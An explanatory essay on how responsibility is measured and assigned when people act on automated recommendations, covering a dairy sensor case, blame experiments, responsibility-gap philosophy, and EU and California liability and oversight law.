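She scores 0.47, although she might as well have rolled a ten-sided die. If the program is right 90% of the time, and equally often when it answers yes and when it answers no, other ways of working give these results:

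| What the person does | Score | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 0 | 90% |
| Departs at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 | 82% |
| Departs only when the program is wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |

A perfect reviewer and a random one get the same score. A reviewer who reverses every answer the program gives gets zero, because her answers are entirely predictable from the program's.

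One possible reply is that the random reviewer did determine some of the outcomes. If she wrongly rejects a shipment of seals and a crusher stops, she caused the stoppage. The measure is defensible as a description of where the variation in outcomes comes from, but much less convincing as a measure of meaningful human involvement, which Douer and Meyer also propose. The random reviewer falls outside the conditions they had in mind, because their mathematical model rules out internal noise and their applications assume a rational operator. But real reviewers get tired and click the wrong button, and a company can't tell from the score alone whether it has measured judgement or carelessness. The company also needs to know how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many good proposals she spoils.

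The measure also leaves out anyone who influenced the decision by shaping the program. When the grid company's managers set the program's priorities in advance, their work counts as part of Y, and therefore as the machine's contribution.

A person's share can also change during a shift. The original model assumes that abilities stay constant, but *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions that develop over time. In this version, a good machine has little influence on an operator who is also good at the task. Her causal responsibility is sensitive to changes in her ability, for instance when she gets tired. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". A score calculated from a rested operator's decisions may therefore be badly wrong for the last hour of a night shift.

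### An alert at a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 large tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent so it can be refilled. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and indicates that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

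Each tank runs empty about 4.8 times a day, so genuine alerts are very common and an alert is right about 99.975% of the time. Operators may still suspect that an alert is false, because they help refill the tanks and may remember refilling that one recently. They estimated that their own sense of whether a tank was empty was right 90% of the time. To check, an operator has to leave the control room for about 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look inside the tank.

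Wrongly flushing a tank costs an average of 5,040 shekels in milk and detergent. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels, because the next production cycle starts late. Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks the tank is still full. His impression is usually reliable, but false alerts are so rare that he is almost certainly mistaken:

- In 100,000 alerts, about 25 are false, and he correctly suspects 22 or 23 of them.
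- The other 99,975 are genuine, and he wrongly suspects about 9,998 of them.
- When he suspects a false alert, the chance that the tank is really full is therefore only about 0.22%.

The expected cost of flushing the tank is 0.22% of 5,040 shekels, or about 11 shekels. The expected cost of inspecting it is about 748 shekels, because the trip would almost certainly be wasted. He should therefore press the button even though he suspects a fault. An inspection would be worthwhile only if his impression were right about 99.8% of the time.

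An operator who keeps costs as low as possible therefore always follows the alert. His action is completely predictable from the sensor's output, so H(X|Y) and his causal responsibility are both zero. Douer and colleagues describe such an operator as little more than a physical link between the alert and the prescribed action.

But the calculation gives him only two options and uses an average over all alerts. A full tank lasts about four hours, so an "empty" alert half an hour after a refill is much more suspicious than one after four hours, and phoning whoever filled the tank costs far less than climbing a ladder. The factory could also have the control system hold any alert that arrives soon after a refill. The 30 tanks produce nearly 3,900 alerts a month, and inspecting every one would cost about 2.9 million shekels to prevent an average loss of 5,040. A software check would cost almost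 nothing per alert. The zero score is therefore a reason to look at the people who could have added such a check.

### What five employees thought

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the dairy and asked them to rate the operator's responsibility for each loss from 0% to 100%. In the first, while the shift supervisor was away from the control room, the operator flushed a tank the supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. In the second, he was tired and flushed a tank that still held some milk several hours after a refill. In the third, he suspected a false alert, went to look and found the tank empty.

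| Who judged | Full tank flushed, 10,000 shekels lost | Part-full tank flushed, 2,000 lost | Needless inspection, 750 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Production-line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

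The operator said following the alert was normal and logical, because alerts arrived many times a day and were very reliable. The supervisor thought the operator could have called him. The production-line worker held control-room operators responsible for such mistakes in general, since his team had to do the extra cleaning.

Most of the operator's colleagues thought he had acted correctly in the third incident, the only one where he departed from the cheapest policy. The quality assurance manager said she always preferred to check when in doubt, even at a small cost. An operator who listened to his colleagues would learn to inspect tanks whenever he felt unsure, spending an expected 748 shekels each time to save 11.

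Five answers are too few to establish a general tendency, and Douer and colleagues call them anecdotal. With one person in each job, nobody can tell whether the supervisor answered as he did because of his position or his personality. He also had a personal interest, since in the first incident a supervisor had filled the tank and then left the room. The first two incidents differ in the size of the loss and in how plausible the alert was, and either difference could explain why the managers were more lenient about the second.

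The managers may also have held the operator responsible because it was his job to choose the right response to an alert, regardless of how much of the outcome he determined. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision. A dairy can reasonably ask the operator to explain what he did, but it is much harder to justify making him bear the loss when he followed the right policy.

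### Judging a single event

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and both heads of the equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning. Banks' fraud systems raise many false alarms, so an ignored warning may have looked just like hundreds of others.

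An inquiry examines a single decision, so it can't use the entropy measure, which needs the probabilities of different actions over many decisions. Douer and Meyer propose two other measures. One is the share of the information behind the decision that came from the person. The other is how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew at the time.

In a worked example, a system watches for a problem that is present in 20% of cases, and it raises an alert. On the system's evidence alone, the chance of a problem is 72%. The person who receives the alert has made her own observation, and on that evidence alone the chance is 1%. Combining both pieces of evidence correctly gives 8%. She dismisses the alert, and the problem turns out to be real.

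To find her share of the information, Douer and Meyer compare the combined estimate with the estimates from each source. They use a standard measure of the distance D between two sets of probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1:

share = D(combined, system only) / [D(combined, system only) + D(combined, person only)] = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 79%

The combined estimate is much closer to hers than to the system's, so she supplied most of the information. Her decision was reasonable because dismissing the alert had by far the better expected result. A person who does everything right will still dismiss a real problem in 8% of such cases. She contributed a great deal to this outcome without making a mistake, which is the opposite of how the dairy operator's managers saw his role.

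The reasonableness score has a technical weakness because it depends on the units used to measure value. It is e raised to the power of the expected value of the operator's action minus that of the best action available. At the dairy, inspecting a tank costs 737 shekels more on average than flushing it when the operator suspects a false alert. The inspection scores practically zero if value is measured in shekels, but e^(−0.737), or about 0.48, if it is measured in thousands of shekels. An inquiry would have to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as unreasonable, because the formula doesn't set that threshold.

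An investigator using either measure also needs to know what the person saw and how reliable the system was. A company that doesn't log false alarms, or what was on the operator's screen, can't show afterwards that ignoring a warning was sensible.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On his account, a person can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if she has enough control over what it does. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and an operator who uses it as instructed can rely on that. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept a gap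 that its usual ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

Some philosophers deny that the gap exists, or that it is inevitable. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that whether anyone is responsible for future machines depends on the arrangements people make while developing them, not on the technology alone. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people hold each other responsible in several ways. They blame someone for a fault within that person's control, but they also demand explanations and expect those involved to put things right.

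Much of the disagreement is about what has to be foreseeable. The spare-parts firm can't predict which of its program's proposals will be wrong, but it knows that about 2% will be. If it runs the program without review, it has chosen that error rate and can fairly be asked to defend the choice. Matthias's defenders can answer that choosing a risk differs from causing a particular harm. Suppose the grid company tests its program thoroughly, but the program later learns a harmful rule that no reasonable test would have found, and a patient dies as a result. The company took a risk that everyone thought acceptable, and nobody seems to deserve blame for the death in the way that a negligent engineer would.

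Whether this leaves a gap depends on whether a serious harm always calls for someone to blame. People don't usually think so when lightning strikes a careful farmer's barn. They may feel differently when a company introduced the danger and profited from it, and that feeling gives the argument for a gap much of its force. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, takes a middle position. It accepts that gaps exist but distinguishes four: gaps in blame, in the ability to explain decisions, in answering to the public, and in people's willingness to take on their duties. A company can close some of these gaps even when nobody deserves blame, for example by keeping records good enough to explain what happened.

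Douer and Meyer use "responsibility gap" more narrowly than Matthias does, to mean the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between people and machines. A better measure could close their gap without closing his, because an inquiry that establishes that the operator contributed 12% of a decision still has to decide whether anyone did wrong.

The dairy's loss was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the sensor was not a learning system and the factory had seen the same kind of failure about once a month. Someone had either accepted that failure rate or never considered whether to reduce it.

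### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

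One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought the valve was shut, misread what was happening in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission found that their actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also found that poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room had contributed to those actions. "Operator error" accurately describes the final step, but it leaves out the people who chose a light that showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position.

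Elish also discusses Air France flight 447. The co-pilots made fatal mistakes, but they did not fly manually at high altitude in their normal work because the automation did it, and the airline and regulators had not required them to practise it.

Sometimes the operator really is at fault, as a later accident shows. In 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been watching her phone. They also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against the inattention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She could have looked at the road, so she had more control than the dairy operator had over a faulty sensor. But Uber had given her hours of monitoring, a task people are known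 to do badly, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

Elish picked well-known accidents and studied how the press and official inquiries described them. Her cases show that blame can fall on the nearest operator, but not how often it does. They also don't provide a way to tell a scapegoat from a careless worker. That would require knowing whether the operator could have recognised the problem and had the time and authority to stop it. Effective oversight requires much the same conditions.

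### People who act and people who watch

Researchers have run experiments on how people divide blame when a machine is involved. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) put 60 engineering students into pairs. One student did a quality-control task, judging from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alert systems in turn. The better one caught 87% of defects and raised a false alarm for 13% of good items, and the weaker one caught 69% and raised a false alarm for 31%. By the entropy measure, a student who used the systems perfectly would have a 12% share of the decisions with the better system and 69% with the weaker one.

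The students who did the task behaved much as the model predicted. They and the people watching them gave similar overall ratings of how responsible the human was, but explained failures differently. Those who did the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system instead of their own limitations, and the watchers gave too little weight to how good the system was.

The difference is smaller than the one at the dairy, where the operator and his managers disagreed almost completely, possibly because the watchers saw every alert and result and so knew how often the system was right, while a manager usually hears only about the ruined milk. Douer and Meyer recommend giving both users and outsiders performance figures for the system and the person. A manager who knew that one of the 3,900 alerts each month is false might judge the operator more fairly.

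### Choices that change nothing

A company can reduce mistakes by blocking an operator's worst options, but the operator may then feel less responsible for what happens. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short flights, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen displayed six actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

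People who had only one action available felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. They could reject the single action but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. People seem to have little sense of deciding anything when they are asked to approve an action and have no workable alternative.

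The people with one option also chose correctly more often and faster than the others. Those with two options did no better than those with six. Restricting people's options therefore improved decisions only when it left them no choice, which makes it hard to say what the human supervisor contributed. Faas and colleagues also found that people with two options felt as responsible as those with six. They warn designers against adding a useless second option just to make people feel responsible.

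The participants were not drone operators, and no real drone crashed. Their feelings don't establish who was responsible. It is unclear whether they shifted responsibility to the AI, because the paper's abstract reports no change in their ratings of the AI, but its results include a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Ratings of the AI's developer did not change.

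Working with a machine doesn't always make people feel less responsible. *Check the box!* draws on research into diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task because they share it, and notes that this also happens with automatic systems. But Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people share a decision about how to divide money, and found no difference in felt responsibility or guilt between those who shared it with a machine and those who shared it with another person. Both findings can be true, since people may feel less responsible whenever they share a decision, whether with a person or a machine.

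### Who outsiders blame

Adding a supervisor can change whom people blame. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* asked people to judge wrongful actions by AI systems and robots, along with the people and companies connected to them. Participants judged the supervisor of a supervised system more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. For everyone else connected to the system, the ratings were higher when it was autonomous. A company that adds a supervisor may therefore shift blame away from itself and towards her, even if she can do very little, which is close to what Elish describes.

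A person may be blamed even when she had little chance to intervene. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated whether the driver would have been aware of the situation and able to take control, so the researchers could compare blame with what participants thought the driver could do.

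The results vary too much to conclude that people always blame the human. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly. Meier, Wylie and Laham offer a possible explanation in *Who's to Blame*. In three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, such as a traffic rule, regardless of whether it was a person or a machine. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

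If people assign blame according to who broke a norm, then how much blame an operator gets depends heavily on the norm she was given. A company that tells her to "monitor the system at all times" is setting a norm she will almost certainly break, because few people can keep watching a quiet screen for a whole shift. When something goes wrong, she will look like the one who failed. If she is instead told to respond to alarms within five minutes, and she does, people will look to the alarms to explain the same accident.

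### Following or rejecting advice in front of a jury

The best evidence on blame after someone follows or rejects a recommendation comes from medical studies in which members of the public judge doctors as a jury would. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case. In each, an AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it and providing standard care did not similarly improve their judgement of him.

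Participants therefore seem to have used two norms, that doctors should give standard care and that they should follow the AI. A doctor who accepts standard advice satisfies both. One who rejects unusual advice and gives the treatment most of his colleagues would have given satisfies only the first.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) examined how people judge radiologists who miss something on a scan. In one case, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in the brain. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Participants were less inclined to side with the patient if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, which agrees with Douer and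 Meyer's advice to show people how well a system performs.

These participants read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to reach a verdict together, and a patient's injury may affect people differently from a missing crate of seals. But the pattern gives anyone who works with recommendations a reason to follow them. If the planner accepts a bad proposal, she can say that the program was wrong too, but if she overrides a good one, there will be a record that she rejected the right answer. She may then accept a proposal she doubts even when she has information about the site that the program lacks, which is when her override would be most useful to the firm.

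## How law and organisations assign accountability

A planner who protects herself by accepting a proposal she doubts is guessing how other people will assign accountability. Her employer assigns part of it through job descriptions, records and discipline, and the law assigns another part through liability, a duty to compensate someone for harm or pay a penalty.

### Five parties and one death

Suppose the grid company operates in an EU country and bought its program for ranking districts. A developer wrote the program, and an integrator connected it to the control room and loaded data on hospitals and factories. A manager accepted that data and put one operator on the evening shift. During a shortage, the operator approves the program's list in 90 seconds, a district loses power, and a patient dies when a home ventilator stops. The family could seek compensation from the company, the developer,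 the integrator, the manager or the operator.

| Party | Duty | What the family must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supply software as safe as people are entitled to expect | A defect, the harm and a causal link, but no carelessness | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available |
| Integrator | The same, if it made the final product or substantially modified the program | The same | The defect lay in a part it didn't change |
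| Grid company | Choose, run and staff the system with reasonable care; answer for careless employees | Carelessness, the harm and a causal link | It took reasonable care, or the patient would have lost power anyway |
| Manager | Take reasonable care in her own decisions | Her own carelessness and its effect | Her decision was reasonable given what she knew, or it was not hers to make |
| Operator | Act as a competent operator would in that position | The same as for the manager | She had no time or information to do better |

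The first two rows reflect the EU's new product liability rules. The other three outline the usual position under national law, which differs between countries.

The causal link is hard to prove because the shortage would have left someone without power in any case. The family has to show that their district would have kept its power if the program had been given data on the ventilators. The company can check this by adding that data and running the program again, but only if it kept that evening's inputs and settings.

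An employer is usually liable for harm its staff cause through carelessness at work, so the family has little reason to sue the operator, who probably couldn't pay much. She has more to fear from dismissal or prosecution, which the table omits. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

If a bad recommendation only costs a business money, contracts usually decide who pays. Suppose the spare-parts program omits a seal, a mill stops and the firm loses €400,000. If the supplier's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, €50,000, the firm bears at least €350,000 of the loss, however bad the software was.

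### Software as a defective product

The Product Liability Directive replaces EU rules from 1985. It counts software as a product (law firm Cuatrecasas, *New directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). Liability is strict, so the family doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. A company that develops a program for its own use also counts as the manufacturer, so a grid company that builds its ranking program in-house takes on the developer's liability as well as its own.

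Most families could be unable to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive helps them in two ways. Once they have presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite.

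The directive also addresses part of Matthias's worry about learning machines. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates the manufacturer still controlled.

Under the directive, a developer can't reduce what it owes the family because an operator approved the list. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm, the manufacturer is liable to the victim for all of it, though it may be able to recover a share from the other person or her employer afterwards.

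The directive has limited reach in industry. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers only damage to natural persons from products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes, such as the stopped mill. Claims against a grid company that merely uses a defective program remain under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make carelessness involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

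### Blaming the machine in California

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule, which Public.Law publishes as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

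The bill doesn't make anyone automatically liable. California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, and someone suing for negligence still has to prove that lack. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. They can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

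If the ventilator death happened in California, the bill would stop the grid company from defending itself by saying that the program chose the district. The company could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the program's mistake, and that defence may work almost as well if the program learned a harmful rule that no test would have found. The bill also still lets companies blame the operator, which is the danger Elish described with her moral crumple zone. The developer, for example, could argue that the operator should have caught the error.

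### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

Product liability compensates people after they are harmed, whereas the EU AI Act tries to prevent harm. The Act divides oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the provider builds the technical means for oversight into the system, and the deployer assigns people to carry it out.

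Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

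These requirements do not mean that a person must approve every action. A controller that changes settings every five minutes can comply if its operator can monitor and stop it. The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias is weak protection, because reviewers in experiments often followed wrong advice.

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A grid company might therefore have to suspend its ranking program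 in the middle of winter, so it needs a fallback list of districts for legal as well as practical reasons.

If the grid company supplies the district data and leaves out people who depend on ventilators or other medical equipment at home, it may be in breach of the duty on input data even if the developer did everything right.

An integrator can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the original provider to help by disclosing documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. An integrator should therefore check the supplier's terms before building a grid program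 on general-purpose software.

Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. The Act doesn't itself entitle the family to compensation, but it can help their claim against a manufacturer. Courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the family suffered.

### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

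These oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery now falls mainly under its own regulation, which the European Commission must update with similar requirements by the same date.

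A system already in service before December 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. The risk of losing it may discourage improvements. If a company adds home ventilators to an old ranking program, that could count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

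The Act treats AI as high-risk when companies use it as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the deployer must also be a company that its government has designated as a "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Two utilities could therefore run the same program under different rules. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists examples from the draft:

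| Resource | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI used as a pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
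| Data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Predicting network load |

The grid company's ranking program probably belongs in the middle column, because it supports decisions about load and shutdown to prevent a collapse. The Act's high-risk rules don't cover the spare-parts program or most programs that only save energy or money.

The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. The draft excludes outage warnings partly because a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. But a missed warning could lead to one through an error of omission, if operators had stopped looking for trouble themselves. The draft also excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, although by the draft's own account its failure could disrupt the electricity supply. Under the July amendment, a system used only for optimisation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health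 and safety. The European Commission's consultation on the draft closed before the EU adopted that wording, so the Commission may have to reconsider the forecasting example in the final guidelines.

Residents gain little from the EU AI Act's high-risk label. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions that companies base on high-risk systems, but it excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. The Act also exempts these systems from the fundamental rights assessment it requires in some other fields. The company has to oversee the ranking program, but Article 86 does not require it to tell a resident why her district lost power.

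### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but even then people usually have the right to contest the result and to have a human intervene.

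The obvious way around the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions is to have an employee click "accept". The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had weighted her data, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

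The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the lender could say that its staff had decided, and SCHUFA could say that it had only produced a score. The lender might not even know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at the real authority, which lay mostly with the score, rather than at the lender's formal authority.

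The ruling applies only when a program uses personal data to reach a result about a particular person. It could apply to a water utility that cuts off households because of their payment-risk scores, or a factory that assigns shifts by scoring its workers. It doesn't apply to decisions about a shipment of pumps. It probably doesn't cover disconnecting a whole district either, because the program ranks places, although the GDPR still governs the register of people with ventilators. Most industrial allocation therefore has no equivalent rule, and a company can keep calling its planner the decision-maker even if she accepts every recommendation the program makes.

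### Owners, logs and approval points

Where the law doesn't say who is accountable for a recommendation, the organisation has to decide. Many start by naming a decision owner. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that companies assume an organisational chart documents human oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who may change the program's priorities, who may stop it at night or who checks the ventilator register. Different people can do these tasks, but each task needs a named person with a deputy and enough authority to do it.

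A decision log records what those people did. In the Canadian Mining Journal's *Canadian mines need an AI decision log before automation scales* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky proposes that mines record five things for each important decision:

1. the AI system and its recommendation
2. the data or operating conditions behind it
3. the accountable reviewer
4. whether she accepted, changed or rejected it, and why
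5. the result, including corrections, rework and near misses

He would test this for 90 days on one kind of work, such as predictive maintenance, with supervisors reviewing the log weekly. If two shifts treat the same recommendation differently, for example, the mine may need better training. His article is a proposal and gives no results from a mine that has tried it.

The spare-parts program makes 20,800 proposals a year, and at 30 seconds each, the planner would need 173 hours to explain every response. If she changes 5% of the proposals and explains only those, she needs under nine hours. But she then has an incentive to agree, because only disagreeing takes an extra half-minute and leaves a permanent record. The firm could also ask her to explain an equal number of randomly chosen acceptances. This would bring the total to about 17 hours and show whether she had looked at the proposals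 she accepted.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs may be too short. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A grid company that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to show that its operator acted sensibly. Automatic logs record what the program did, so they may also miss the most important evidence, which is what the operator knew. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend keeping linked records of the source data, recommendation, decision, action and effect, with an entry each time one software agent hands work to another.

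Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, calls for human approval at critical and irreversible steps instead of continuous monitoring, according to an opinion piece in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication. Under the framework, technical limits restrict what each agent may do, and separate "watchdog" agents monitor its behaviour and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

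This saves attention for the decisions that need it, but someone has to identify the irreversible step. Suppose an agent ships one pump a day from a store of ten. The firm could reverse any of these shipments, but after ten days the store is empty, and a site whose last pump fails has to shut down. The approval rule should therefore depend on how much stock is left as well as the size of each shipment. In the power shortage, people have to approve earlier, when they set the priorities. A watchdog agent, like any separate safety check, raises no alarm if it relies on the same incorrect data as the agent it watches.

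### Signing for ore in the ground

The mining industry has long made named people responsible for technical judgements that outsiders can't check. Before a mine exists, investors rely on an estimate of how much metal the ground contains, called a resource estimate. The JORC Code, used in Australia and New Zealand, requires a named "competent person" to take responsibility for a published estimate. Canada's National Instrument 43-101 calls this professional a "qualified person". Both require at least five years' relevant experience and membership of a professional body that can discipline its members.

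The estimate depends heavily on judgement, because drill cores sample only a tiny part of a deposit. Geologists have to decide where the ore ends and how to estimate the grade between the holes. Ten million tonnes of rock at an estimated 1.2 grams of gold per tonne would contain 12 tonnes of gold. If the true grade is 0.9 grams, the rock contains only 9 tonnes.

If an AI program draws the boundaries and fills in the grades, the geologist's signature can no longer mean that she worked out the estimate herself. It could mean that she has checked the estimate well enough to defend it, which is what investors need, or only that she will take the blame. Professionals already sign for calculations done by software and junior colleagues, so the rule can accommodate AI, but only if the signer can find the AI's mistakes.

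She could remove 20 of 200 drill holes, have the program estimate the deposit from the other 180, and compare its predictions with the 20 holes she removed. If it predicts 1.2 grams where those holes average 0.9, she needs to find out whether the difference is due to chance or a fault before she signs. She could also repeat the estimate with a simpler method, move a doubtful boundary to see how much the gold estimate falls, and visit the site. If she can't explain why the program predicted rich ore in an area with few holes, she should leave that ore out or classify it as less certain.

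*Artificial intelligence in mineral resource governance* (Samal and Usero, 2026) proposes a framework in which AI agents make audits of resource estimates more consistent and easier to trace, while professionals keep oversight. Such an agent could compare thousands of entries that a tired auditor would skim. The agent is a weaker check if it uses the same model as the program that made the estimate.

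The geologist's signature is meaningful because she has weeks to examine the estimate, can refuse to sign, and may lose her professional standing if she signs carelessly. An operator with 90 seconds is also exposed to blame, but has neither enough time to examine the decision nor the power to refuse. The grid company could apply the mining rule by having a named engineer test and sign the program's priorities before winter, but it would have to accept that she might refuse.

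### Making the company pay or blaming the individual

Strict liability for the company gives it a reason to take precautions that no employee could take alone. Suppose a register of home ventilators costs €40,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a death from 2% to 0.5%. If the company must pay €4 million for any such death, the register saves it an average of €60,000 a year and is worth buying. If the family has to prove carelessness and succeeds only half the time, the average saving falls to €30,000, which is less than the register costs. If the operator alone has to pay and has only €50,000, the register saves the company nothing. It saves the operator an average of €750 a year, but she has no authority to buy it.

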